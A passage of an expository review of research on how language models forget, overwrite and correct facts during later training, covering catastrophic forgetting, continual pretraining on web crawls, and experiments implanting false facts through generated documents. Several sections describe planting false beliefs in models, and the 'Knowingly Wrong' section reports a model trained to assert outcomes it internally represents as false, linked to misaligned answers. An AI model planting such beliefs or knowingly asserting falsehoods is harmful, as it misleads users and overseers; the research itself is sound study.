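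The wording of the question often mattered more than frequency. Rewording it changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in a single model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, inserting about 128 tokens of irrelevant text on plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. The same kind of text had the opposite effect in some other model families. Instruction tuning made Qwen3 models rely less on memory and Ministral models rely more on it.

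Fouilhé and colleagues measured how often a country appears, not how often the training text names one capital rather than another. The difference hardly matters for capitals, because few pages name any city but Warsaw as the capital of Poland. It does matter for a famous football club, because fame increases the number of reports about both coaches. The model's answer may then be hard to change, but the club's fame doesn't determine whether that answer is A or B.

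## What later training does to facts already learned

When the training order of a released model is unknown, researchers can train the finished model further, so that the new text comes after everything the model learned before. These experiments can show that later text replaced an earlier answer. But they usually lack a comparison run in which the same text comes first, so they can't fully separate the effect of its late position from the effects of its repetition, its narrow subject matter or the learning rate.

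### New answers for old cues

McCloskey and Cohen studied this problem in a small neural network in 1989, using a task that Barnes and Underwood had given human volunteers thirty years earlier. The volunteers learned a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. The network's input also identified the list, so the network had the information it needed to keep both answers, as a language model does when a report on a coach includes the year.

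People forgot the first list gradually, but the network forgot it almost at once. After enough training on the second list to reduce people to about 50% correct on the first, the network got almost none right. When tested on the first list, it tended to produce something close to the answer from the second. Yet when McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on both lists together, it learned all the pairs. They also tried changing the learning rate and the number of units, and giving the network extra practice on the first list, but none of this prevented the forgetting.

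The network could also forget old answers when the new ones didn't contradict them. In another experiment, it learned 17 sums that involved adding one, then 17 that involved adding two. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the second, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

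French attributes this "catastrophic forgetting" to networks storing all their knowledge in one shared set of weights, which is also what lets them generalise. The review also describes two findings that make the problem look less severe for language models. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often, but not always, relearn it very quickly. Networks already trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain suffered much less interference when they learned more of it. A pretrained language model is in roughly that position, so the 1989 results probably overstate how fast it forgets.

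### Ten later facts

Modern models can still forget quickly when they learn facts one at a time. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. After training on each fact, they merged the changes into the model's weights and moved on to the next.

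The experiment compared two kinds of training text. The first repeated the same statement many times in two formats. The second presented the fact in 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and scenarios that showed a consequence of the fact. The test questions were new to the model, and some required it to use the fact, for example to decide whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer counted as correct only if it reached the exact conclusion.

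One experiment tested whether a model retains an early fact after training on ten later ones. The researchers separately varied how they wrote the early fact and the later ones. They repeated this for 24 early facts with three random seeds each. The table shows the share of questions about the early fact that the model still answered correctly at the end.

| How the early fact was written | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
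|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised retention of the early fact by 37.6 percentage points on average. Making the same change to the early fact had no clear effect on its retention, which fell by 2.4 points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). Varied examples made a fact more useful immediately after training but did not protect it from later training. Extra practice on the first list was equally ineffective in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments.

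A longer test gave a similar result. The researchers taught the model twenty facts one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly if they had used repeated statements throughout, and 46% if they had used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

When the model failed, it often gave an answer that belonged to a more recent fact. After twenty repeated-statement updates, O'Neill and colleagues looked at the facts for which the model got every question wrong. Of its 327 wrong answers about them, 225 contained material from a fact learned later. The later facts were about other things, so this recency effect occurred without any contradiction between early and late text. The model no longer gave the right answers, but it may still have retained traces of the facts.

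Repeated statements may do more damage partly because they change the weights more. Twenty-four steps on one sentence produced a larger total change than 24 steps on varied examples, and the researchers did not match the sizes of the two changes. Some of the forgetting may also come from general damage to the model. Even with varied examples, its average score on a small set of general knowledge, mathematics and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty updates.

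Two remedies were of limited use. In the first, distillation, the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had the fact in its prompt. Accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the model trained on answers the copy had written, and 27% or 31% when it trained on its own answers, depending on how the researchers measured the mismatch between the model and the copy. Ordinary training on varied examples gave 46%. The second remedy added a penalty that pushed each update to use different directions in the weights from earlier updates. Accuracy on questions that required using an earlier fact was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

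Pretraining should cause less forgetting than either condition in the experiment, because each batch covers thousands of subjects and no single fact determines 24 training steps in a row. The experiment is closer to a developer adding facts to a released model one by one.

### Replacing an answer the model already has

The facts in O'Neill and colleagues' study competed with general knowledge, not with each other. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model learns a new answer to a question it may already be able to answer. Their model first memorises pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, then learns from a few ordinary questions that the symbol stands for a relation such as "mother" or "author".

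The overwriting test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After overwriting, the model gave only the new answer for 29.1% of the memorised facts, both answers for 37.2%, only the old answer for 12.2% and neither for 21.4%. The new answer therefore appeared for about two-thirds of the facts and the old one for about half.

Wu and colleagues asked about each relation in ten wordings, let the model write 50 tokens, and checked whether a name appeared anywhere in the text. A fact can therefore count as "both" if one wording brings out the old answer and another the new one, or if a single response contains both names. This result does not show that the model considered the two answers equally likely or knew which was current. A model might name coach B when asked "Who coaches the club?" and coach A when asked to complete "The club's head coach is". By the definition of belief used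 here, which claim the model believes then depends on the wording of the question. The test also provides little evidence about firmly established beliefs, because the original model knew only 30.0% of the facts.

The same method also lowered accuracy on facts that the new ones did not contradict, and how much depended on the learning rate. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Learning rate | New facts | Old facts about the same relations | Old facts about other relations |
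|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58% | 71% |
| 0.000001 | 23% | 55% | 68% |
| 0.000003 | 91% | 42% | 55% |
| 0.000008 | 95% | 35% | 41% |

At the lowest rate, the model kept its old facts but learned few new ones, and no rate avoided this trade-off. But when the model wrote its own answers, its accuracy on old facts about other relations rose from 17% to 26% at the middle rate. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method preserves unrelated knowledge, a conclusion that fits the written answers better than the multiple-choice results.

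### How many false statements it takes

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of conflicting claims in continual pretraining. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible false version, such as hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck. They wrote several hundred texts about each fact in the styles of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. The false version appeared in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for 12,000 small steps each.

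| Share of false texts | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% in the largest model |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but in the detailed results, the figure reached that level only when a large majority of the texts were false. At most doses, 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous. If about 30% were ambiguous, the false version made up roughly 10% of the clear answers at the lowest dose, 43% at the middle dose and 80% or more at the highest.

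These shares are close to the shares in the new text, although the models had learned the true answers during a far longer pretraining run. The one-number model from the section on mathematics predicts this. Suppose a share q of the new texts name B, the model currently gives B a probability of p, and each exposure has step size s. The average change in the log-odds of B is then

q × s(1 − p) − (1 − q) × s × p = s(q − p)

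The change stops only when p reaches q. Earlier learning determines how far p has to move, but not where it ends up. After enough further training, an apparent recency effect therefore reflects how often each claim appears in the recent text. The true answers kept a small advantage at a 50% share, possibly because p had not fully reached q or because related knowledge supported the old belief.

The switch was often sudden. When all the texts were false, a model's preferences stayed stable for about 1,000 steps, then moved visibly. At four texts per step, that is fewer than 80 false texts about each fact. Gradual changes in the weights can produce a sudden switch, because the favoured answer flips as soon as one probability passes the other. In the one-number model, if all the texts are false, the probability of the false answer also rises slowly at first and fastest when it is about one-third.

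There was some evidence of deeper belief, since models trained on false texts for up to about 300 steps could give fluent, coherent reasons for a false answer. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answer, but their explanations broke down into repetition. They also did much worse on a test of common sense, so heavy training had damaged more than the selected facts. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false one.

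Replacement would probably be harder in ordinary continual pretraining than it was in this experiment. The new text contained only these 52 facts, so no unrelated documents separated the exposures. In a normal web mixture, the model might forget much of each false text before it was trained on the next one.

### How long a conflicting claim lasts

In an older study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) measured that kind of forgetting. They wrote five paragraph-length claims that contradicted common knowledge, each in 200 different phrasings, and inserted them into the fine-tuning of PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters. They then continued training it on ordinary instruction data. To test recall, they gave the model the surrounding paragraph and checked whether it predicted the unusual keywords.

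After 200 presentations, the model still recalled the keywords 10,000 steps later. After only ten, it forgot quickly at first, but the forgetting then levelled off, and it still recalled some keywords after 10,000 steps. A single presentation every 1,200 steps was enough for it to predict the keywords correctly.

Claims that conflicted with common knowledge lasted longer than both ordinary paragraphs with the same keywords and versions with the words in random order. Surprise alone can't explain this, since jumbled text is also surprising. Sun and colleagues suggest that models remember moderately surprising text best, as people often do, but the result is tentative because it rests on only five claims.

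The claims may have survived because the later training had little to do with them. The researchers compared the direction in which the weights moved during training on a claim with the direction during ordinary fine-tuning. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.003, versus 0.88 between two consecutive blocks of training on the same claim. The conflicting claims also affected the model's answers to other questions. After learning the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, the model also gave 79 for their running speed.

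Each batch held only two texts, so every insertion made up half of a batch, far more weight than a sentence has in pretraining. The later training was also short by pretraining standards. The learning rate was 0.00005, which adds up to 0.5 over 10,000 steps. The *Octen-WebGR* model had forgotten more than half of its pairs by then, though it had to produce an answer without the surrounding text. The study shows that a claim can last for thousands of steps when nothing contradicts it. It doesn't test whether the claim would survive later text that supported the original fact.

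### Eleven years of web pages, month by month

Developers who update a model with new web text face the same trade-off on a much larger scale. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated these updates with 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. In the main runs, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on about 3 billion tokens from each later month, in date order.

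The researchers compared several ways of preserving older knowledge. The most effective was replay, which mixes text from earlier months into each update. In one version, half of each month's tokens were new and the rest came equally from all earlier months. In another, every month so far had an equal share, so new text made up less than 1% of the last update. The researchers also compared two learning-rate schedules that raised the rate at the start of each month and then lowered it. One used the same peak every month, while the other gradually lowered the peak over the years.

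Each model's score was its log perplexity minus that of a model trained on all the months together. A score of zero means the two models predicted the text equally well, and 0.08 means the updated model's perplexity was about 8% higher.

| Method | Text from the current month | Text from earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| Same peak rate, no replay | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| Falling peak rate, no replay | −0.002 | 0.058 |
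| Same peak rate, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Falling peak rate, half replay | 0.016 | −0.002 |
| Same peak rate, equal share for every month | 0.044 | 0.001 |

Without replay, the models predicted recent text best and older text worst, a recency effect across web text as a whole. Using replay for half the training data removed about nine-tenths of the decline in performance on older text and made the models slightly worse at new text. Giving every month an equal share preserved performance on old text slightly better but made the model much worse at new text. Lowering the peak learning rate had a similar but weaker effect. In the schedule with a constant peak, the best peak was a thirtieth of the rate used in the first month. A higher peak worsened every score, while a lower one preserved performance on old text but made the model worse at new text.

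The best combination of replay and learning rate nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computing power. Replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, a library from 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than PyTorch. It also helped with mathematics questions on the Stack Exchange sites but hurt with programming questions on Stack Overflow, where good answers change faster.

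The recency effect was much weaker for facts. Li and colleagues measured how well the models predicted proper nouns in Wikipedia passages that had changed between versions, which would include the name of a club's new coach. Without replay and with the same peak rate, the score (lower is better) was 0.018 on earlier versions and 0.026 on the current one, so the model had no advantage on current facts. This may be partly because the average for earlier versions gives more weight to later models, which had trained on more text. But the models also often did best on a given month's Wikipedia years after training on that month's crawl.

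Later crawls repeat old facts, as they did in the Kyutai runs, so a model trained in date order keeps seeing them. Even so, the Kyutai models did best on the year just before their cutoff. The two results may differ because Kyutai's questions asked for the right answer in a given year, while the TiC-LM test measured how well a model predicted names in a passage that might itself reveal the period. Li and colleagues tried to measure accuracy on such questions but found the results too noisy, so we can't tell from their experiment which coach a model would name.

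### When recency wins

These results differ so much partly because the later training overlapped with the earlier facts to different degrees. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes this with a simple model of factual memory. In this model, the network represents each subject, such as a city or a club, by a list of numbers called a key, and scores each possible answer. The network forgets a fact when a wrong answer starts to score higher than the right one, for example when "Greece" overtakes "Italy" for Milan.

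Let k be the key of the subject in a new fact, and k′ the key of a subject the model already knows. One training step on the new fact changes the score of answer y for the old subject by approximately

η × [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × (k · k′)

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_new are the output vectors for answer y and the new answer, and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The bracketed part determines how strongly the step raises or lowers an answer. The last part, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of that change reaches the old subject. At an overlap of 0.3, the old subject receives 30% of the change it would receive at an overlap of 1.

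The researchers trained a model on 10,000 new facts about four kinds of subject. The kinds whose keys overlapped most with the old subjects' keys before training caused the most forgetting. A direct contradiction is the extreme case, because reports naming coach A and coach B are about the same club and have nearly the same key. The push towards B should therefore apply almost in full to the old belief. It weakens as the model learns B, because ū then approaches the output vector for B.

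Overlap between new and old facts can also hide an old fact that no later text contradicts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new people. When the new people's facts overlapped with both old sets, the model forgot both slowly. When the new facts overlapped only with B, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then declined slowly.

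They explain this with a small network in which all keys have a common part of strength α. If the new answers all come from one region of the vocabulary, their errors share a direction δ, and training moves every old fact's internal state by about −αδ per unit of training. For example, training only on Polish clubs might make a model favour Polish names even for the coaches of Spanish clubs. The Spanish answers would still be distinguishable from one another, but a Polish name would score higher than all of them.

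The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, the part of the state specific to each fact shrinks. This helps at first, when the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong, but hinders the model once it has learned the facts about them. Training then reverses the shift, and the old answers return. Without normalisation, the collapse in the small network was permanent. With or without it, small changes specific to each fact continue to build up and cause the final decline.

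The result can therefore depend on when a researcher tests the model. A test during the collapse would show a strong recency effect, and a test after more of the same training would show a weaker one. But Palit and colleagues found that old facts recovered in a pretrained language model only when the new subjects gave no clue to their answers, and a club's name often does give a clue to its coach's nationality. The facts that recovered were also about people other than those in the later training. If the later text gives a new answer for the same club, learning it changes the old answer, so there is no reason to expect the old answer to return.

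A model is most likely to believe the later claim when the later text is about the same subject, rarely repeats the old answer, and is trained on at a learning rate high enough for the new answer to overtake the old one. Continual pretraining on a narrow set of documents can easily meet all three conditions. An update with ordinary web pages often fails the second, because new crawls include old match reports naming coach A. Replay deliberately brings back old pages. This protects other knowledge, but any undated reports about A among those pages also support the outdated answer.

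## Whether late corrections displace an established claim

Suppose several news sites wrongly report that a football club has appointed coach B, when coach A still has the job, and a model learns the error. Later training text could correct the error by no longer mentioning B, by stating that A is the coach, or by stating that the club never appointed B. These three kinds of correction affect a model very differently.

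Most of these experiments, like those in the previous section, add the new text to a finished model, so they can't show whether it would have worked better earlier in training.

### Leaving the false claim out

If later text mentions neither coach, it doesn't push the model towards A or B. In the one-number model from the section on mathematics, the log-odds don't change. A real model will gradually forget both claims, but forgetting them doesn't by itself restore the true one.

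In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether later training displaces a false claim. They first trained existing models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. In one study with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the training data included 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones for each target country. They then trained the models for another 2,048 steps on geography statements about other countries. Before this extra training, 121 of 165 written answers began with the false capital. Afterwards 146 did, and the number rose in all three runs.

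Practice on short geography statements may have caused the rise by making the models more likely to begin an answer with a city's name, without strengthening the false claim. But the false capitals survived training on fresh text that left out the target countries. In single runs, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the false capital in 11 of 12 test sentences after this training, and Gemma 2 9B did so in all 12.

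The extra training in the Qwen study was too light to cause much forgetting. It ran for 2,048 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. Summed over those steps, the learning rate comes to about 0.006, roughly a fiftieth of the sum at which the *Octen-WebGR* model began to forget. A far longer run might make the model forget the false capital, but it would probably weaken its memory of the true one too.

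### Stating the true claim

Training on true statements worked much better. After 2,048 steps, the Qwen models favoured the true capital in 163 of 165 comparisons, compared with 14 of 165 after the training that left out the target countries. The Llama and Gemma models also stopped giving the false capital, and did not return to it during another 512,000 tokens of unrelated text.

The true capital's lead was smaller than it would have been without the false statements. Its median lead in log probability was between 4.5 and 5.1 in the corrected Qwen models, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in models that received the same correction but had never trained on the false capitals.

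Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the models could use the corrected fact to make a decision. They devised a game with eight city cards, one of which names a country's capital. The model, which can't see the cards, answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The answers that would be correct for any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer can't change the pick.

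False beliefs affected these decisions less than they affected direct answers. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models favoured the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked its card in only 3% to 21% of games. That was 2 to 14 percentage points more than for models trained on true statements.

Correcting the fact did not always correct the models' decisions. In a second Qwen study, false statements replaced the true ones rather than appearing alongside them. After correction, the models favoured the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but only 10.8% of their games ended with the right card, slightly worse than picking at random. Before correction, the figure was between 81% and 94%. Models that trained on true statements throughout and then received the same correction reached 88.4%.

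Learning a false claim and then unlearning it apparently damaged the corrected models' ability to answer this kind of question at all. Even on questions whose answer was the same for both capitals, they got only 39% right, compared with 86% for the control models. The old claim doesn't seem to have caused these failures directly, since the corrected models' answers led to the false capital's card in only 25 of 825 games, when random picks would have chosen it about 103 times.

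It is unclear how general this damage is. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, correction lowered accuracy in the game only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the corrected models did not consistently do worse than the controls. In Llama and Gemma, even the control models lost much of their ability to make decisions after the correction, so the extra training could have caused this. The clearest result comes from three runs of one small model, with 11 countries in each.

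A correction can also fix one part of a claim and leave another part uncorrected. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led models to repeat the arson claim in 58% of answers when the number was 24 and in 67% when it was 183. Passages that described charges never led models to repeat the claim, even when the number was 183.

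If a later article changes only the number, a model can thus go on learning the false story. The number also lasted less well than the story. In models trained on the original posts, replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48 as training continued. But the researchers also checked whether each reported number was above 50 or 100, which the true figure of 24 is not, and wrong results on this test rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text also tended to give numbers that were too high, so the posts explain only part of the overestimation.

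### Saying that the claim is false

Denial is the least reliable of the three, and whether it works depends heavily on the wording. In May 2026, researchers described a failure they called negation neglect, in which models trained on documents that label a claim false end up stating the claim as true.

Researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. They generated varied documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the content was false. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on each claim's documents. To measure belief, they asked 50 questions per claim, some of which challenged the model's answer or approached the claim indirectly.

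| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No training on the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings made almost no difference in training, although the same model mostly heeded them when the documents were in its prompt. Reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not help either. Warnings in training also had little effect on GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose above 97% even when the documents described the claims as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true.

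Two changes reduced the effect. When the documents also said what had really happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, belief fell to 39.9%. When the researchers wrote new documents with the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The 7% was for the claim that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied this when asked openly, but still tended to fill in "dentist" when completing a sentence about him.

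The training loss helps to explain why wording matters so much. If W is a warning and C is the text of the claim that follows it, the loss on the two is

loss = −log p(W) − log p(C | W)

The second term falls when the claim becomes more probable after the warning. The same weights compute the claim's probability with and without the warning, and nothing in the formula keeps that probability low when the warning is absent. Training on a sentence stating that Sheeran did not win does not train the model to predict that he did.

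But a model can also fit the labelled documents without believing the claim. The researchers trained a model on such documents together with 150 questions and answers that denied the claim or did not mention it. The model predicted new documents just as well as one trained without those answers, and it mostly denied the claim when asked. When the researchers removed the questions and answers and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to assert the claim. Training therefore seems to favour weights that represent the claim as true, though the researchers could not fully explain why.

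In a related earlier experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the most implausible claims, even when it identified which parts were false. When asked, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy.

In one format, an instruction to pretend did keep a model from asserting false facts outside the pretense. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that opened with a set of false facts and an instruction to act as if they were true. Without that opening, the model no longer asserted them. The researchers suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role rather than what it treats as true. Alternatively, because the opening already contained the facts, the model may have been able to predict the rest of the chat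 without storing them in its weights.

Two other results support the second explanation. In an informal test, the negation neglect researchers put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and excluded that paragraph from the loss, which prevented the model from learning the claim at all. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports a similar experiment, in which a short tag stating the false fact preceded each document and was excluded from the loss. Without the tag present, the model did not believe the fact after training at a learning rate of 0.00006, but it did after training at two higher rates, so whether this method works depends on the learning rate.

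### Objections to negation neglect

In an online discussion of the results, several readers doubted that the effect extends to pretraining, because models that ignored every label should believe that Harry Potter is real. The researchers replied that many documents discuss Harry Potter coherently as fiction, which is closer to the wording that worked in their experiments. They also described an unpublished test in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more implausible claims, belief ended near 0%.

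That test is unusually relevant because it mixed a claim with its denial in equal amounts, and the denial prevailed. But the models already treated these claims as false, so the result is weaker evidence of what happens when a denial contradicts an established belief.

Other readers suspected that the training method caused the effect. The researchers had used LoRA, and one reader asked whether lower learning rates and more varied text would change the result. The effect persisted when the researchers changed the number of weights that LoRA adds, but they did not test training all the weights. Another objection was that a normal pretraining batch also contains true statements about the race, which would penalise a model for naming Sheeran in every context. The drop to 39.9% when the documents named the real winner is consistent with this.

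Models may also need to learn from other text what a label means, as they did with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliability tags. The negation neglect researchers tested this in a small experiment, with mixed or negative results. In a follow-up, the forum user gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false, but that attributing the document to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who rejected it, lowered belief significantly. Models may encounter these forms of denial more often in ordinary text.

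These tests presented the false claim and the warning together, to models that initially rejected the claim. The results show that models often learn the content of a false document despite an attached warning. None of the tests examined whether a later, well-worded denial can undo a false belief the model already holds, and this is still largely untested.

### How deeply a model holds a fact it learned late

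Implanting a false fact in a finished model poses the same problem as correcting an error. In both cases, late text has to displace an answer the model learned earlier, and the training algorithm doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. Experiments with false facts can therefore show how completely a late claim can replace an earlier one.

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments, trying to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods. In the first, they put a persuasive statement of the fact in the prompt. In the second, they used model editing to link a subject to a new answer. In the third, they trained the model on about 40,000 generated documents consistent with the fact, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

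Model editing was the least successful method. It often changed one answer without changing how the model reasoned about related matters. Prompted models used the false fact in the indirect tasks described in the first section but often abandoned it when challenged. Models that learned facts from documents also used them in those tasks and kept most of them when challenged.

Longer reasoning didn't help models recover the true fact. The researchers trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on six of the false facts and encouraged it to question what it knew. Its answers hardly changed as its reasoning grew to about 1,200 tokens, and it switched between the true and false claims partway through in at most 10% of cases. Belief in the false facts also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

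How plausible a fact was beforehand made a large difference, as the results for document training show.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Held under challenge; internally indistinguishable from true facts |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour | Held under challenge; three of five internally indistinguishable |
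| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held under challenge; internally distinguishable |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often failed under challenge; internally distinguishable |

For the last column, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A standard probe, trained to separate ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. It did the same for prompted facts, even though those were easy to dislodge, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a deep belief. The table uses a stricter test, with probes trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true facts in Llama 3.1 8B. Even if a probe can tell them apart, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because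 the probe may be detecting some other peculiarity of generated documents.

A change of coach is most like the events before the cutoff, because the earlier answer is in the training text but a different one wouldn't contradict anything basic about the world. A late claim of this kind can apparently replace an early one quite thoroughly if enough text supports it. Models usually began to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about it, or 1 to 5 million tokens, which is far more than most corrections receive.

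With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed direct answers but made models much more likely to apply the fact elsewhere. So a correction that many websites copy word for word might change what a model says about the coach without changing its answers to related questions.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a similar difference between telling a model what to say and giving it a coherent account. For each of 12 recent events, they generated two sets of false answers. One set came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The other came from a model given a description of a world where that outcome and its consequences had happened. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on the answers alone, with the instructions removed.

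After either kind of training, the model asserted the false outcome. To find out whether it still represented the true one, the researchers measured

surviving belief = (mean probe score of true statements − mean probe score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated text

A positive value means that the probe still rates the true outcome higher. For most events, the value fell below zero after training on the coherent account, so the probe now rated the false outcome higher. After training on the instructed answers, the probe more often still rated the true outcome higher, even though the model's answers stated the false one.

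As a side effect of the mismatch, the more a model still represented the truth after learning to deny it, the more often it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Across the events, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The coherent account caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. A true correction that a model learns to repeat without adopting might have the same side effect, though Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only false corrections.

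### Do strong beliefs resist change?

In an informal experiment posted on a forum, late text seemed to shift a model's firmly held beliefs more than its uncertain ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The experimenter trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on obviously false facts, then used a probe to estimate the probability the models assigned to related statements. Statements with initial probabilities near 0 or 1 moved more than those near 0.5. The rank correlation between a statement's initial probability and its change averaged −0.67 for consequences of the false fact and −0.39 for their negations.

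This is weak evidence that firm beliefs are easier to overturn, because a value near 0 has more room to rise than to fall, and a value near 1 has more room to fall. Measurement error also moves extreme values towards the middle, since a statement that scores too low the first time will tend to score higher the second time. Unrelated statements showed no clear trend, so error is probably not the whole explanation. But training on false facts also made the probe worse at separating ordinary truths from falsehoods, which pulls extreme values towards the middle whether or not the model's belief in a given statement has changed.

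A belief that changes more can also end up weaker. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's value rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for a false claim about baking and from 0.85 to 0.94 for a claim about a new dwarf planet. The increase for the baking claim was about four times as large, but its final value was much lower. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that the probability a model gives a claim before training predicts how well the claim takes hold, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most tests.

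### Corrections that never reach the training text

A correction can compete with an error only if the training text contains the correction. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched four public datasets for passages that an official body had later corrected. The European Union corrects its laws in separate documents, and the body that publishes Internet standards keeps a separate list of errata. Both leave the original text online. Scientific journals publish notices when they retract papers.

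| Corrected material | Dataset searched | Errors or retracted papers found |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws | EurlexResources, a legal dataset | 1,989 of 2,082 |
| EU laws | FineWeb-2, French and Italian web pages | At least 124 of 1,764 |
| Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb, English web pages | At least 60 of 2,321 |
| Retracted papers | peS2o, a scientific dataset | About 12,200 of 38,422 |

Some of the uncorrected errors matter. The French version of one EU directive told employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two. In a random sample of 100 errors from the legal dataset, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the law. For about 79% of the retracted papers in peS2o, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction. Only 2 of the 60 errors in Internet standards had their corrected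 wording on any page collected after someone reported the error.

The counts are uncertain because a single AI model, Claude, did the readings and classifications, and a law student checked only a few examples. Several planned accuracy checks failed, and Gracia then changed the method or measured the error rate separately. A further check lowered the count of copied legal errors from 124 to about 116. A stricter rule about dates lowered the count of errors in standards from 60 to 2, mostly because a migration in 2019 had changed the recorded dates of many errata. The result for the legal dataset is clearer, since Gracia found no correction documents in the files checked.

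Gracia also asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on a correction. The models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version in 57% of the 295 replies, and when they gave one, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. When shown both passages, they picked the corrected one in 53% of cases, close to chance. When Gracia labelled the passages with their dates and said which came from a correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

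This doesn't show that missing corrections caused the wrong answers. A model was no more likely to prefer the erroneous wording after training on a collection that included the legal dataset than before. Labels that work in a prompt also may not work as well when added to training text. The experiments on negation neglect found a large gap between the two.

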